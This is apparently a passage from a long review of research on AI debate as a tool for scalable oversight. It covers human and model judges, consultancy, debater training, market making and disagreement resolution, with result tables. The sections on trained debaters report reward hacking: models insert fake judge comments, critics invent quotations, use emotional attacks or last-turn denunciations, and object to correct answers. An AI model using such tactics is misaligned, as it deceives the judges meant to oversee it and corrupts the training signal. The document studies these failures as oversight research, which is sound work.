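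The human debaters revealed only 3.5 per cent of the story on average, and they quoted less per round than the consultants did. Michael and colleagues suggest that a debater's claim became more credible when a well-informed opponent had failed to refute it. The judge in the sum game makes the same kind of inference, which depends on the opponent's skill. In 46 per cent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had left out important evidence. In a third of the wrongly judged debates, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides, so nobody could respond to the judge's latest reasoning.

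Obfuscated arguments had been a significant problem in the physics debates but were not here. A debater who can quote the story can expose a falsehood more easily than one who must find the flaw in a long chain of reasoning.

Debate had an advantage over consultancy when the AI debaters were stronger. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used a model to pick the most persuasive. Human judges who hadn't seen the story being debated were right 88 per cent of the time with debate, 78 per cent with consultancy and 60 per cent with no help. Letting the judge question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

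Software checked the quotations here too. Without this check, Khan and colleagues point out, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer was right. Their result therefore applies to judges who can trust part of the evidence, and in many disputes judges have no such evidence.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

Judges start with no opinion about a story they have never read. Carro and colleagues tested whether debate could correct opinions that people already held, in experiments with 507 participants on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. On the topic of supersonic aircraft, participants first said whether they thought humans had built any that worked. They then chose between two more specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded research into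 supersonic aircraft and concluded they weren't viable. They also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. About half of the participants began with the wrong general belief.

Some participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each assigned to argue for one of the specific statements in three turns of at most 100 words. Other participants questioned a single copy that argued for one statement. Everyone then chose again. The percentages in this table come from the paper, and the head counts are calculated from them.

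| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 38 of 92 (41.3%) | 41 of 80 (51.3%) |
| Right after | 53 of 92 (57.6%) | 39 of 80 (48.8%) |
| Wrong at first, then right | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Right at first, then wrong | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Average confidence | 58 before, 68 after | 57 before, 73 after |

The improvement with debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028, corrected for multiple comparisons). The debate group started below 50 per cent, so random switching would probably have improved its accuracy a little. But people who were right switched much less often than those who were wrong, whereas random switching should have affected both about equally. A single consultant changed more minds than a debate did, about equally in both directions, and left people more confident.

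The final accuracy is still low. If 92 people answered by tossing coins, there would be about a 9 per cent chance that at least 53 of them would be right. Participants who started with the wrong general belief improved from 20 to 44 per cent accuracy, but 44 per cent is still worse than guessing. A developer who used these verdicts for training would reward the wrong debater in about four out of ten debates.

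The participants had much less evidence than the judges of the story debates. In one debate about the 1970s ban, a debater pointed out that Concorde had carried passengers from 1976. The other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. A participant who had never heard of Concorde could not check either claim, because the rules forbade looking anything up. Carro and colleagues also wrote the debated statements themselves and did not have experts in each field verify them.

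### Whether the benefit carries over to related questions

Someone who has learned from a debate that supersonic airliners existed should do better on other questions about them. Carro and colleagues tested this with 89 further participants, who read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic, such as whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Before the debate, 50.6 per cent answered the first question correctly, and afterwards 58.4 per cent answered the second correctly.

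The paper presents this as a sign that the benefit transfers, because final accuracy is almost the same as when people answered the question they had read about. The statistics don't support that conclusion. The corrected p-value for the comparison with guessing is 1.0, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for accuracy runs from 49 to 67 per cent. The interval for the difference between the two debate conditions runs from −15 to +13 percentage points, which is consistent with both full transfer and none.

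A clear result would have been valuable, since this measure comes closest of any in these experiments to showing whether a judge has learned something about the subject. A judge can pick the right statement because one debater sounded more competent, but that impression helps less with a question the debaters never discussed.

### What confidence predicts

Judges' confidence predicts whether they are right, but not as well as one would like. Carro and colleagues pooled the participants from two of their experiments who had read a debate on the question they answered, and found that 61.3 per cent were right. Among those who put their confidence at 75 or more, 74 per cent were right. Among those at 85 or more, who were only 28 per cent of the total, 75 per cent were right. The confidence scale ran from "not at all" to "extremely" confident, so 85 doesn't necessarily mean a probability of 85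 per cent, but an error rate of 25 per cent is still high for people this confident.

Participants who were less sure before the debate gained about four percentage points more from it than the others, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

The story experiments differ on whether judges are overconfident. In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, judges who were at least 95 per cent sure were right only 88 per cent of the time. Judges in the study by Khan and colleagues tended to be underconfident. When the researchers discarded verdicts from finished transcripts with confidence below 75 per cent, they kept 65 per cent of the questions and accuracy rose to 94 per cent. Developers could likewise train only on confident verdicts, but how much this helps appears to depend on the questions and the judges.

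### Votes and discussions among judges

Carro and colleagues also provide the main evidence on human juries. They sorted participants who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, whose members never met, and worked out how each group would have voted. With a simple majority vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the voter's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Both improvements are statistically significant (p = 0.028).

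Most of the groups' gain from debate would have been there without any voting. Across the three experiments that supplied the members, 190 of 324 participants (58.6 per cent) were right after the debate. If three judges with that accuracy made independent mistakes, their majority would be right 62.8 per cent of the time, very close to the actual 62.5. So taking the majority vote of three judges seems to have added about four percentage points. Weighting the votes by confidence added less than three more, raising the number of correct groups from 45 to 47. The debaters were not trained against these juries, so the experiment can't show how accurate a jury would be if debaters looked for mistakes its members share.

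In another experiment, 127 participants read a debate and then discussed it online in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent after they read the debate, though the increase was not significant after correction. After the discussion it was 62.2 per cent. Average confidence meanwhile rose from 66 to 71. Another 105 participants each held a discussion with two language models assigned opposite sides. Accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, which could easily be chance, and confidence rose from 71 to 76.

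Discussion might therefore bring a jury closer to a common p-belief, since its members become more confident and hear what the others think. But these groups were no more likely to be right, and, as in the example of Ann and Ben, people can agree without having learned anything.

### Judges with strong opinions

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on a subject many people care about, COVID-19. The judges were 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views on it and half with sceptical ones. They assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that home-made cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical masks. GPT-4o played both debaters in 448 sessions and a consultant in another 448. The judges could question it between rounds.

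| Judges' prior beliefs | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| mainstream | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 56.0% |
| sceptical | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |
| all | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |

Judges with mainstream views were 15 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For the sceptics, the gap was smaller because they also improved with a consultant. It was about 5 points, which may be due to chance (p = 0.2). The overall result therefore doesn't show that debate is especially good at changing sceptics' minds.

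Much of debate's advantage came from judges who started out right and stayed right. Mainstream judges went from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6 per cent of debates and 22.9 per cent of consultancies. When judges were wrong but highly confident, debate corrected a third of them and consultancy corrected 42 per cent, though that difference may also be due to chance. Carro and colleagues found the same pattern. A second debater seems to help mainly by stopping the first from talking people out of a correct belief.

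Rahman and colleagues also measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and the truth. Lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with consultancy. Always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25, so judges did worse than that baseline with consultancy and only slightly better with debate.

Consultants in these experiments argue for the wrong answer about half the time. A real AI system may be right far more often, and its users may know which answer it prefers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recreated this situation by telling 192 participants that a model was usually but not always correct. The model, a version of GPT-4, could answer 75 per cent of the questions correctly by itself. Half the participants read its arguments for both answers before talking to it. Reading them helped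 when the model was wrong but made no difference overall. To be useful in such a setting, debate has to make judges more accurate than they would be if they simply believed the model, and that gets harder as models improve.

### How to test for common knowledge

All these experiments record which answer the judge chose, and most record how confident the judge was. One also tests for effects on a related question. None reports what judges thought the debaters believed, or what debaters thought the judge believed.

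The experiment by Michael and colleagues came closest. At every turn, the judge stated a probability for each answer. A proper scoring rule, like the one in the physics debates, gave judges a reason to be honest, and each extra round took a small deduction from their score. The debaters could see the judge's probabilities throughout, but they didn't tell the judge their own opinions. They rated how defensible the official answer was only after the debate, when they had already seen that answer.

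A judge in that experiment could still make a good guess at what the debaters knew. Both debaters had read the story, so if the judge was 90 per cent sure of an answer, the debater arguing against it probably knew it was right. But this inference depends on how the experiment was set up, and it wouldn't work for a question on which the debaters themselves might be mistaken.

To test this directly, researchers would privately ask the judge and both debaters, before the debate, how probable they think the claim is and what probability they think each of the others would give. They would ask the same questions after the debate but before revealing the correct answer, because if everyone trusted the researchers, revealing it would itself create common knowledge, like the teacher's announcement to the muddy children. The change in the answers would show what the debate had contributed.

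Estimates alone cannot establish common p-belief. In the sum game, the judge's average estimate of Bob's probability would be 91 per cent, but there is an 82 per cent chance that Bob is certain and an 18 per cent chance that he gives the claim only 50 per cent. The researchers should also ask each party how likely it is that all three give the claim at least 90 per cent. If everyone's own probability and everyone's answer to this question are at least 90 per cent, the first two levels of common 0.9-belief hold. A third question could ask how likely it is that everyone has passed the second level, but few people could answer reliably much beyond that.

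Here are some invented results for the end of a debate.

| Judge's probability for the claim | Judge's probability that all three give it at least 90% | Debaters' own probabilities | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94% | 97% and 96% | consistent with common 0.9-belief, if the debaters' answers to the second question are also high |
| 95% | 50% | 97% and 96% | all three believe the claim, but the judge doesn't know that |
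| 50% | 0% | 1% and 1% | the debaters share a belief that the judge has not learned, as with an obfuscated argument |

An accuracy score for verdicts would count the first two cases as equally successful if the claim were true.

The debaters' answers must not be able to influence the verdict, or the debaters would give whichever answers helped them win. With human debaters, researchers could keep the answers sealed and pay for accuracy, scoring the probabilities against the truth and the estimates against the other parties' reports. With AI debaters, they could ask the questions of a copy that had no side to defend, though its answers might not reflect whatever had guided the debater's arguments.

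Researchers would also need to check whether the judge's beliefs about the debaters were accurate. When judges say there is a 90 per cent chance that everyone is convinced, they should be right about nine times in ten. With 100 such answers, researchers could measure that rate to within about six percentage points. They could also ask the same questions of people who know the rules and the debaters' qualifications but haven't read the transcript. If those people guessed the debaters' beliefs just as well, reading the debate would not have made the judge's guesses more accurate.

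Finally, the researchers could show everyone the sealed probabilities, ask for new ones, and repeat this until nobody changed their answer. Ideal reasoners with a common prior would end up agreeing if they trusted one another's reports. If real participants still disagreed, the researchers could ask each one whether they doubted the others' honesty or judgement.

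## What experiments with model judges and trained debaters have found

Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 judgements from language models, about 150 times as many as from people. Judgements from models are much cheaper and faster to collect, and training requires many of them because the debaters learn from each one. Most researchers therefore use a weaker model as the judge instead of a person, and hope that the gap in ability between it and the debaters resembles the gap between a person and a more capable AI system.

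Model judges resemble human judges only to a limited extent. A model judge has usually learned from much the same text as the debaters, so it may already understand their concepts and share their blind spots. A person may fail to follow an argument that a small model could follow, or hold misconceptions that the model doesn't have. However, developers may use each generation of models to judge the training of the next, in which case experiments with model judges test something close to the real arrangement.

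### Debates with nothing hidden from the judge

In many of the experiments with people, the debaters had read a story that the judge hadn't. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested whether debate also helps a judge who sees everything the debaters see but is less able, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated questions from nine collections, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. When the debaters could quote an article hidden from the judge, all but the weakest judge did better with a debate than alone, though every judge did best by reading the article itself. When nothing was hidden, the results were mixed on questions about mathematics, logic and general knowledge.

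| Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | lower |
| GPT-3.5 | higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | no clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | lower |

Gemma 7B was probably too weak to make use of the debates, and Gemini 1.5 Pro could gain little from debates between copies of itself. The best evidence about supervising a stronger system comes from the two judges of intermediate strength, which debate helped only a little, if at all.

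Debate had a clearer advantage when the stronger model was mistaken. Kenton and colleagues found that when a lone consultant argued for the answer it would have given anyway, the judge was convinced about as easily by wrong answers as by right ones. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at rejecting wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests why debate helps some judges and not others. In its protocol, a proposer writes a computer program or solves a visual puzzle, and a critic says whether it agrees with the solution. Both then argue for their positions, and a weaker judge labels the solution correct or incorrect. Neither debater has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong. The baseline is a consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its solution without a critic.

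The researchers scored judges by macro-F1. Each of the two labels gets a score that combines how often the judge is right when using that label with the share of solutions deserving the label that receive it. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores, so a judge who approves everything scores badly.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | programming | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt |
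| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | programming | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the first three pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the last two it was no better, so the judge could learn little from it. Those two judges also did less checking when a critic was present. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had checked the solution itself 82 per cent of the time after a consultancy, but only 31 per cent after a debate. After debates, it mostly summarised the critic's disagreement, treating it as testimony.

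In the three successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. Debate therefore brought the judge roughly to the critic's level but not beyond it, though two parties who pooled different information could in principle do better than either alone. In programming, a second consultant did not close the gap, so the benefit there didn't come merely from extra computation.

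Five pairings are too few to settle what determines whether debate helps. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, later added mathematics problems and concluded that a judge needs a minimum level of capability to benefit. Their paper had said that a judge's raw capability did not predict whether debate would help. The results for the three programming judges fit either explanation. The one that benefited was also the best programmer, solving 65 per cent of the problems alone, compared with 59 and 52 per cent for the others.

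### What further rounds add

In these experiments, nearly all of debate's effect came from the critic's first statement, whereas the judge in the vacation example might change sides after every statement. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94 to 99 per cent of the time. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant effect when they cut debates from three rounds to one.

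An unchanged verdict doesn't show that the parties have converged, because the judge's probability that a program is correct could rise from 55 to 95 per cent without changing the label. The proposer and critic could not change their positions during the debate, so a pair that started in disagreement had to end in disagreement. They also kept returning to the whole solution in their rebuttals, whereas each round of the sum game moves the dispute to a smaller question. The results suggest that repeating a dispute adds little, but they don't show whether narrowing it would help.

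Further rounds may matter more when debaters are strongly optimised to satisfy the judge. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used selection as a substitute for training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, and the researchers calculated the effect of keeping the judge's favourite from a growing number of them. On programming problems, choosing from more solutions raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. A single critique prevented this, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On formal proofs, however, the rebuttal lowered accuracy. The main experiment covered only 28 problems, so these differences between programming and proofs may not hold more generally.

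### Judges that already have an answer

Carro and colleagues gave model judges the same kind of debates about unfamiliar science that they gave to people, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. The judges answered before and after reading the debate.

| Judge | Right before | Right after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
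| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

The paper contrasts these results with the improvement among people, but the people started at 41 per cent accuracy. A judge who is usually right has few wrong answers to correct and many right answers that a debate could turn wrong. If a judge who is right 85 per cent of the time changes one answer in ten at random, its accuracy falls to 78 per cent, which is about Claude Sonnet 4's final accuracy. GPT-5.2 improved from the same starting point, so it must have changed a much larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones.

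The researchers instructed some models to hold a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed, so that the judges would be wrong more often. Under this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13 to 8 per cent after a debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4 to 20 per cent. These results are weak evidence about mistaken judges, because a model that keeps the false belief may just be following instructions.

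Carro and colleagues also had panels of judges discuss the debates. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, the panels' accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent. They reached agreement largely by adopting the majority view, with judges in the minority changing their answers 54 per cent of the time and those in the majority only 5 per cent. In panels of seven drawn from different models, which did not have to reach a consensus, individual judges' accuracy rose from 58 to 64 per cent after discussion.

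### What debaters believe and what they argue

If debaters always chose the side they believed, the judge could learn their opinions from their choices. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* tested whether they do, using questions of morality and opinion, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The researchers asked four models each question several times in different words, and kept the 145 questions on which all four were consistent. They then described to each model a judge whose character conflicted with its view, told it to persuade that judge, and let it choose a side.

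The models mostly stopped picking the side that suited the judge when the researchers left out the description of the judge. The debaters had been adapting to a fictional judge described in their instructions, while the real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had been told to be objective. So even a judge with no leanings may be unable to infer a debater's opinion from the side it picks.

All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. The researchers see this as support for the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But when both debaters spoke at the same time, the judge chose the same side of a question in about 85 per cent of its verdicts, even though the debaters swapped sides. If the judge already shared the debaters' opinions, the debaters would win more often when defending those opinions, whether or not sincerity improved their arguments.

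The arguments gave little sign of sincerity. Another model compared pairs of arguments by the same debater without knowing what the debater believed, and rated the insincere ones as clearer and more relevant. Since the questions had no agreed answers, the experiment can't show whether the correct side wins more often when debaters are sincere.

### Training debaters to win

A model that has just been told to debate may behave differently from one that has learned to win. Kenton and colleagues point out that debate's theoretical guarantees apply only once training on the judge's verdicts has converged.

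In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model by having it debate itself about stories the judge couldn't read. Model judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Judges didn't become more accurate when consultants were trained to persuade them without an opponent. The researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, so they couldn't test whether training would make a system's own answers more truthful.

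*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports a Google DeepMind experiment that did test this. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judge supplies the training reward. Reward hacking means earning that reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well. In the experiment, Alice solves a competition-style mathematics problem, Bob criticises her solution in a limited number of words, and a weaker judge votes eight times on whether her final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes she wins, and Bob's is the remaining share. The same network plays both roles, and the judge never changes.

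| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| judge reads Alice's solution | 72.6% |
| judge also reads Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| computer compares Alice's answer with the correct one | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the first and last rows. The two-point improvement is modest, and it is less certain than it appears because the statistics were calculated as if repeated attempts at the same problem were independent. The more important difference appeared later in training, when Alice's accuracy stayed close to its peak with Bob but fell without him while her reward kept rising. This stability would be especially valuable on questions with no known answers, where developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall.

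### How trained models exploit the judge

Without an opponent, Alice learned to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob into her solutions. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of her solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a small model was trained on its own verdicts on school mathematics problems. The share of its answers that it approved rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 per cent. The new answers also misled judges from other model families. After training, judges from three families all accepted 255 answers that they had not all accepted before, including 117 that all of them had rejected. A jury of different models may therefore still share the weaknesses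 that training exploits.

An opponent can also exploit the judge. In an experiment posted online in 2026, a proposer and a critic were trained on mathematics problems with a weak judge. The proposer's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a longer version of the debate, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and then denounce it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The proposer apparently kept improving because the judge was still more likely to accept a correct solution than a wrong one. The published curves come from a single run, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

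Google DeepMind's Bob had the same tendency. Without a word limit, he wrote long critiques and soon won almost every debate. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left him less room to explain a subtle mistake. The researchers also weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question.

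When Alice could reply to Bob, the weakened judge stayed reliable for longer, and Alice's accuracy nearly matched what she achieved with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, a reply made no difference. An extra round may be most useful to a judge who can't check the solution alone, which is the situation debate is meant for. The verdicts improved, but the exchange became less honest because Alice also used her reply to shout in capital letters and accuse Bob.

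The experiments disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found no measurable benefit from selecting better critiques. In preliminary tests at Google DeepMind, critics that didn't learn gave no better results than having no critic. Selecting among 50 solutions puts much less pressure on the judge than a full training run, so a critic that doesn't learn may be enough at first but fail later.

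### Whether trained play is honest

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models under the rules of prover–estimator debate, which has a proven guarantee about its equilibria. They trained Llama models with one to eight billion parameters on questions about long stories. The estimator's errors fluctuated without clear improvement, and the prover earned rewards near or below zero. In the smallest model, the prover's behaviour barely changed.

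Guan and Hou conclude that models may be unable to learn honesty by the usual training methods, even when the incentives favour it in equilibrium. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the models could hardly play the game. In a sample debate, the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator kept giving probabilities near 50 per cent. The researchers also rewarded the estimator for agreeing with a stronger model's answers, whereas the theory makes its reward depend on the prover's. The experiment shows that small models struggle with the protocol, but not whether larger ones would find the honest strategy.

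Google DeepMind's debaters learned, and their play appeared to settle. The researchers matched versions of Alice and Bob from different points in training against each other. After about 40 per cent of training, neither side kept improving consistently, and there was no obvious cycle of strategies defeating one another. This is compatible with an equilibrium, but the test used only strategies that training had already found, so a better one might exist that neither debater had tried. No one has proved that the equilibrium of this game is honest.

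Alice moved towards giving correct answers. Even when the researchers told her to give wrong ones, she learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, presumably because it was easier to win that way. This is encouraging, though an instruction is easier to override than a dishonest aim acquired in earlier training.

Bob, by contrast, became less likely to follow his instruction to confirm correct solutions. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, even though about three-quarters of Alice's answers were right. Most of his objections were therefore to correct answers. He had an incentive to object, because under the rules he gained whatever Alice lost and could never gain by agreeing with her.

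Bob, the stronger model, could recognise many mistakes that he had trouble getting the judge to see, so ignorance was not the main problem either. When the researchers rewarded him for classifying solutions himself, he learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones fairly well. When they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, he improved only slowly.

Early in training, a concession from Bob would have given the judge some evidence about what he believed. Once Bob objects to nearly everything, the judge learns almost nothing from the fact that he objects. Training can thus keep the verdicts accurate while making it harder for the judge to know whether Bob thinks Alice is right.

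## Protocols that aim at agreement instead of victory

Debate gave Bob no reward for agreeing with Alice. Two other designs aim for a settled answer. Market making stops when no further argument would change the judge's mind, and disagreement resolution stops when two advisers give the same answer.

### Predicting what the judge will believe

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed market making in *AI safety via market making* (2020). The method trains two models, a predictor and an adversary. It works as follows for a yes-or-no question.

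1. The predictor states the probability that the judge will say yes at the end.
2. The adversary writes an argument meant to move that prediction as far as possible, in either direction.
3. The predictor takes the argument into account and makes a new prediction.
4. The two models repeat steps 2 and 3 until the prediction stops changing.
5. The judge, having seen all the arguments, gives a final probability.

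The adversary's reward is the size of the shift it causes. The predictor's reward depends on how close each of its predictions is to the judge's final probability.

Suppose the claim is that Bali is the better destination. Early in training, the exchange might go like this.

| Adversary's argument | Prediction that the judge will choose Bali |
|---|---|
| none yet | 70% |
| the passport will not arrive in time | 20% |
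| expedited service takes only two weeks | 80% |
| the flight leaves in ten days | 5% |
| nothing more that would move the prediction | 5% |

The adversary has no fixed side and argues against whatever the predictor currently forecasts. If the judge ends at 5 per cent, the predictor learns to predict 5 per cent from the start, and the adversary then has nothing to add. Developers deploy only the predictor. Without having to hear any arguments, users get a forecast of what they would believe after hearing all the relevant ones.

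The name comes from prediction markets. Suppose a share costs 40 cents and pays a dollar if the judge says "no", and a trader knows an argument that would make "no" 70 per cent likely. The trader can buy the share, make the argument and expect a profit of 30 cents. A stable price therefore suggests that nobody has such an argument. Similarly, if a capable adversary can't shift the prediction, no available argument would change the judge's mind.

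### Stable but false

This guarantees only that the judge's belief is stable. In the earlier example, a judge who misreads a handwritten 1 as a 7 gets a total of 37 instead of 31. If the judge sees a 7 every time they look, no argument for 31 will succeed. The predictor then gets the highest reward by predicting 37, even if it correctly calculates the total as 31. Hubinger accepts that people might find some false arguments more convincing than any true ones, even after hearing every rebuttal. One commenter pointed out that the adversary could also persuade the judge to stop reading, which would stabilise any belief.

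A false belief can also be stable because it rests on another false belief. This problem came up when Rohin Shah compared market making with debate for adding up a long list of numbers. The judge needs about 20 rounds in a debate over a million numbers, but in market making, a judge who can add only two numbers at a time and has no reason to trust the adversary's partial sums would need about a million arguments.

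Hubinger responded by letting the adversary cite the predictor's own figures for each half of the list. The predictor must be right about single numbers, because the judge can check those, and then about pairs, then fours, and so on up to the full list. He thought the same reasoning could extend to every problem a computer can decide.

Shah replied that this works only if each question depends on smaller ones. Otherwise the predictor could justify 8 − 5 = 2 by 2 + 5 = 8, and 2 + 5 = 8 by 8 − 5 = 2. A judge who can check only the algebra connecting the two answers will find nothing wrong. In a debate, the opponent can point out a short circular argument like this, because the transcript shows the whole line of argument.

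### Whether the prediction settles

Shah also doubted that the predictions would always settle. Suppose the question is how many of a huge number of coins landed heads, and the judge's estimate is the number of heads revealed so far plus half the number of coins still hidden. Each coin the adversary reveals moves this estimate up or down by half a coin. If the adversary picks coins at random, the predictor can't foresee which way the estimate will move, so the adversary can always gain by revealing another. If the predictor were right from the start, the adversary would get no reward, so the adversary has a reason to play differently.

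Hubinger responded that the adversary should be myopic, taking the current prediction as given and caring only about its next reward. In the Bali example, an adversary that wasn't myopic would also have a reason to make its three points separately, because that would earn shifts of 50, 60 and 75 percentage points, or 185 in total, compared with 65 for making them all at once. When Shah asked how to train a myopic adversary, Hubinger suggested inspecting the models' internal workings during training, but said it was unknown whether this would work.

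Some questions may take too long to settle. The commenter Wei Dai imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea, a question people are still arguing about. If training stops after a fixed number of rounds, the predictor learns to forecast the judge's opinion at that point. Nobody knows how a predictor trained only on questions that settle will handle one that doesn't.

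The first broad test, *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025), avoided most of these problems by leaving out the judge. One copy of a language model stated its own probability for a claim while another copy tried to change that probability. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points on average for Qwen models, depending on the test, but changed by only −1 to +3 points for GPT models. The exchange ended when the last three probabilities were within 20 points of each other, so a model that went from 45 to 55 to 62 per cent would count as settled even though it had changed sides. The researchers assumed that both copies argued in good faith.

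### Advisers who may change sides

Disagreement resolution has no adversary. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea from human mediation, where a mediator helps the parties settle a dispute themselves. Its protocol has these steps.

1. Two advisers answer a question independently and give their reasons.
2. Each reads the other's reasons, lists the points of conflict and says who has the stronger case on each. The aim is to find the crux, the premise or inference on which the disagreement depends.
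3. Each either keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and states its confidence as low, medium or high.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree, or for at most five rounds.
5. A weaker judge gives the final answer, and may overrule the advisers even if they agree.

If exactly one adviser starts out right, each round has four possible results.

| Adviser who is right | Adviser who is wrong | Result |
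|---|---|---|
| keeps its answer | switches | agreed and right |
| switches | keeps its answer | agreed and wrong |
| keeps its answer | keeps its answer | still split |
| switches | switches | still split, with sides swapped |

In one example, the task was to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once, and to pick out an intermediate result. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o chose 6 and offered 3 × 7 + 3 = 24, which leaves out a 7 and contains no 6. In the first round each adopted the other's answer, and in the second both switched back. In the third, GPT-4o switched to 3/7 again while Claude kept it, finally noting that GPT-4o's calculation used only three of the numbers. If GPT-4o had kept its answer in the first round, the two would have agreed on 6 and stopped.

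### What the theorem assumes

Jiang and colleagues state a theorem that a sufficiently weak judge does at least as well with disagreement resolution as with debate, provided the advisers are well calibrated. They assume that one adviser starts with the right answer, that the judge nearly always accepts an agreed answer, and that the weakest judges can only guess between two conflicting answers. Debaters may not change sides, so they still disagree when the debate ends, and such a judge is right about half the time.

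The measure of calibration, β, is the Brier score of an adviser's confidence in its answer. An adviser that is at least 50 per cent confident in a wrong answer adds at least 1/4 to the average squared gap. It can therefore be wrong at most 4β of the time, and both advisers are right at least 1 − 8β of the time. This beats guessing if β is below 1/16. (The paper's formal definition uses confidence in the correct answer instead. On that definition the proof fails, because an adviser who was certain of the wrong answer would get a perfect score of zero.)

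The condition is much stricter than calibration in the usual sense. An adviser that says 70 per cent and is right 70 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its β is 0.21. To have a β below 1/16, an adviser must end up right more than three times in four. The theorem is therefore close to the claim that a weak judge should accept the agreement of two reliable advisers, and it doesn't show that talking makes them reliable.

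The tested models did not meet the condition either. Their average β over all moves was between 0.24 and 0.27, about what they would have scored by always saying 50 per cent. The researchers counted "high" confidence as 75 per cent, so no adviser, however accurate, could have scored below 1/16.

### The comparison with debate

The experiment used 620 multiple-choice questions at graduate or expert level, with GPT-4o-mini and the small model Gemma-3-4B as judges. Each figure is the percentage of questions answered correctly.

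| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| advisers argue separately | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| better adviser alone | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

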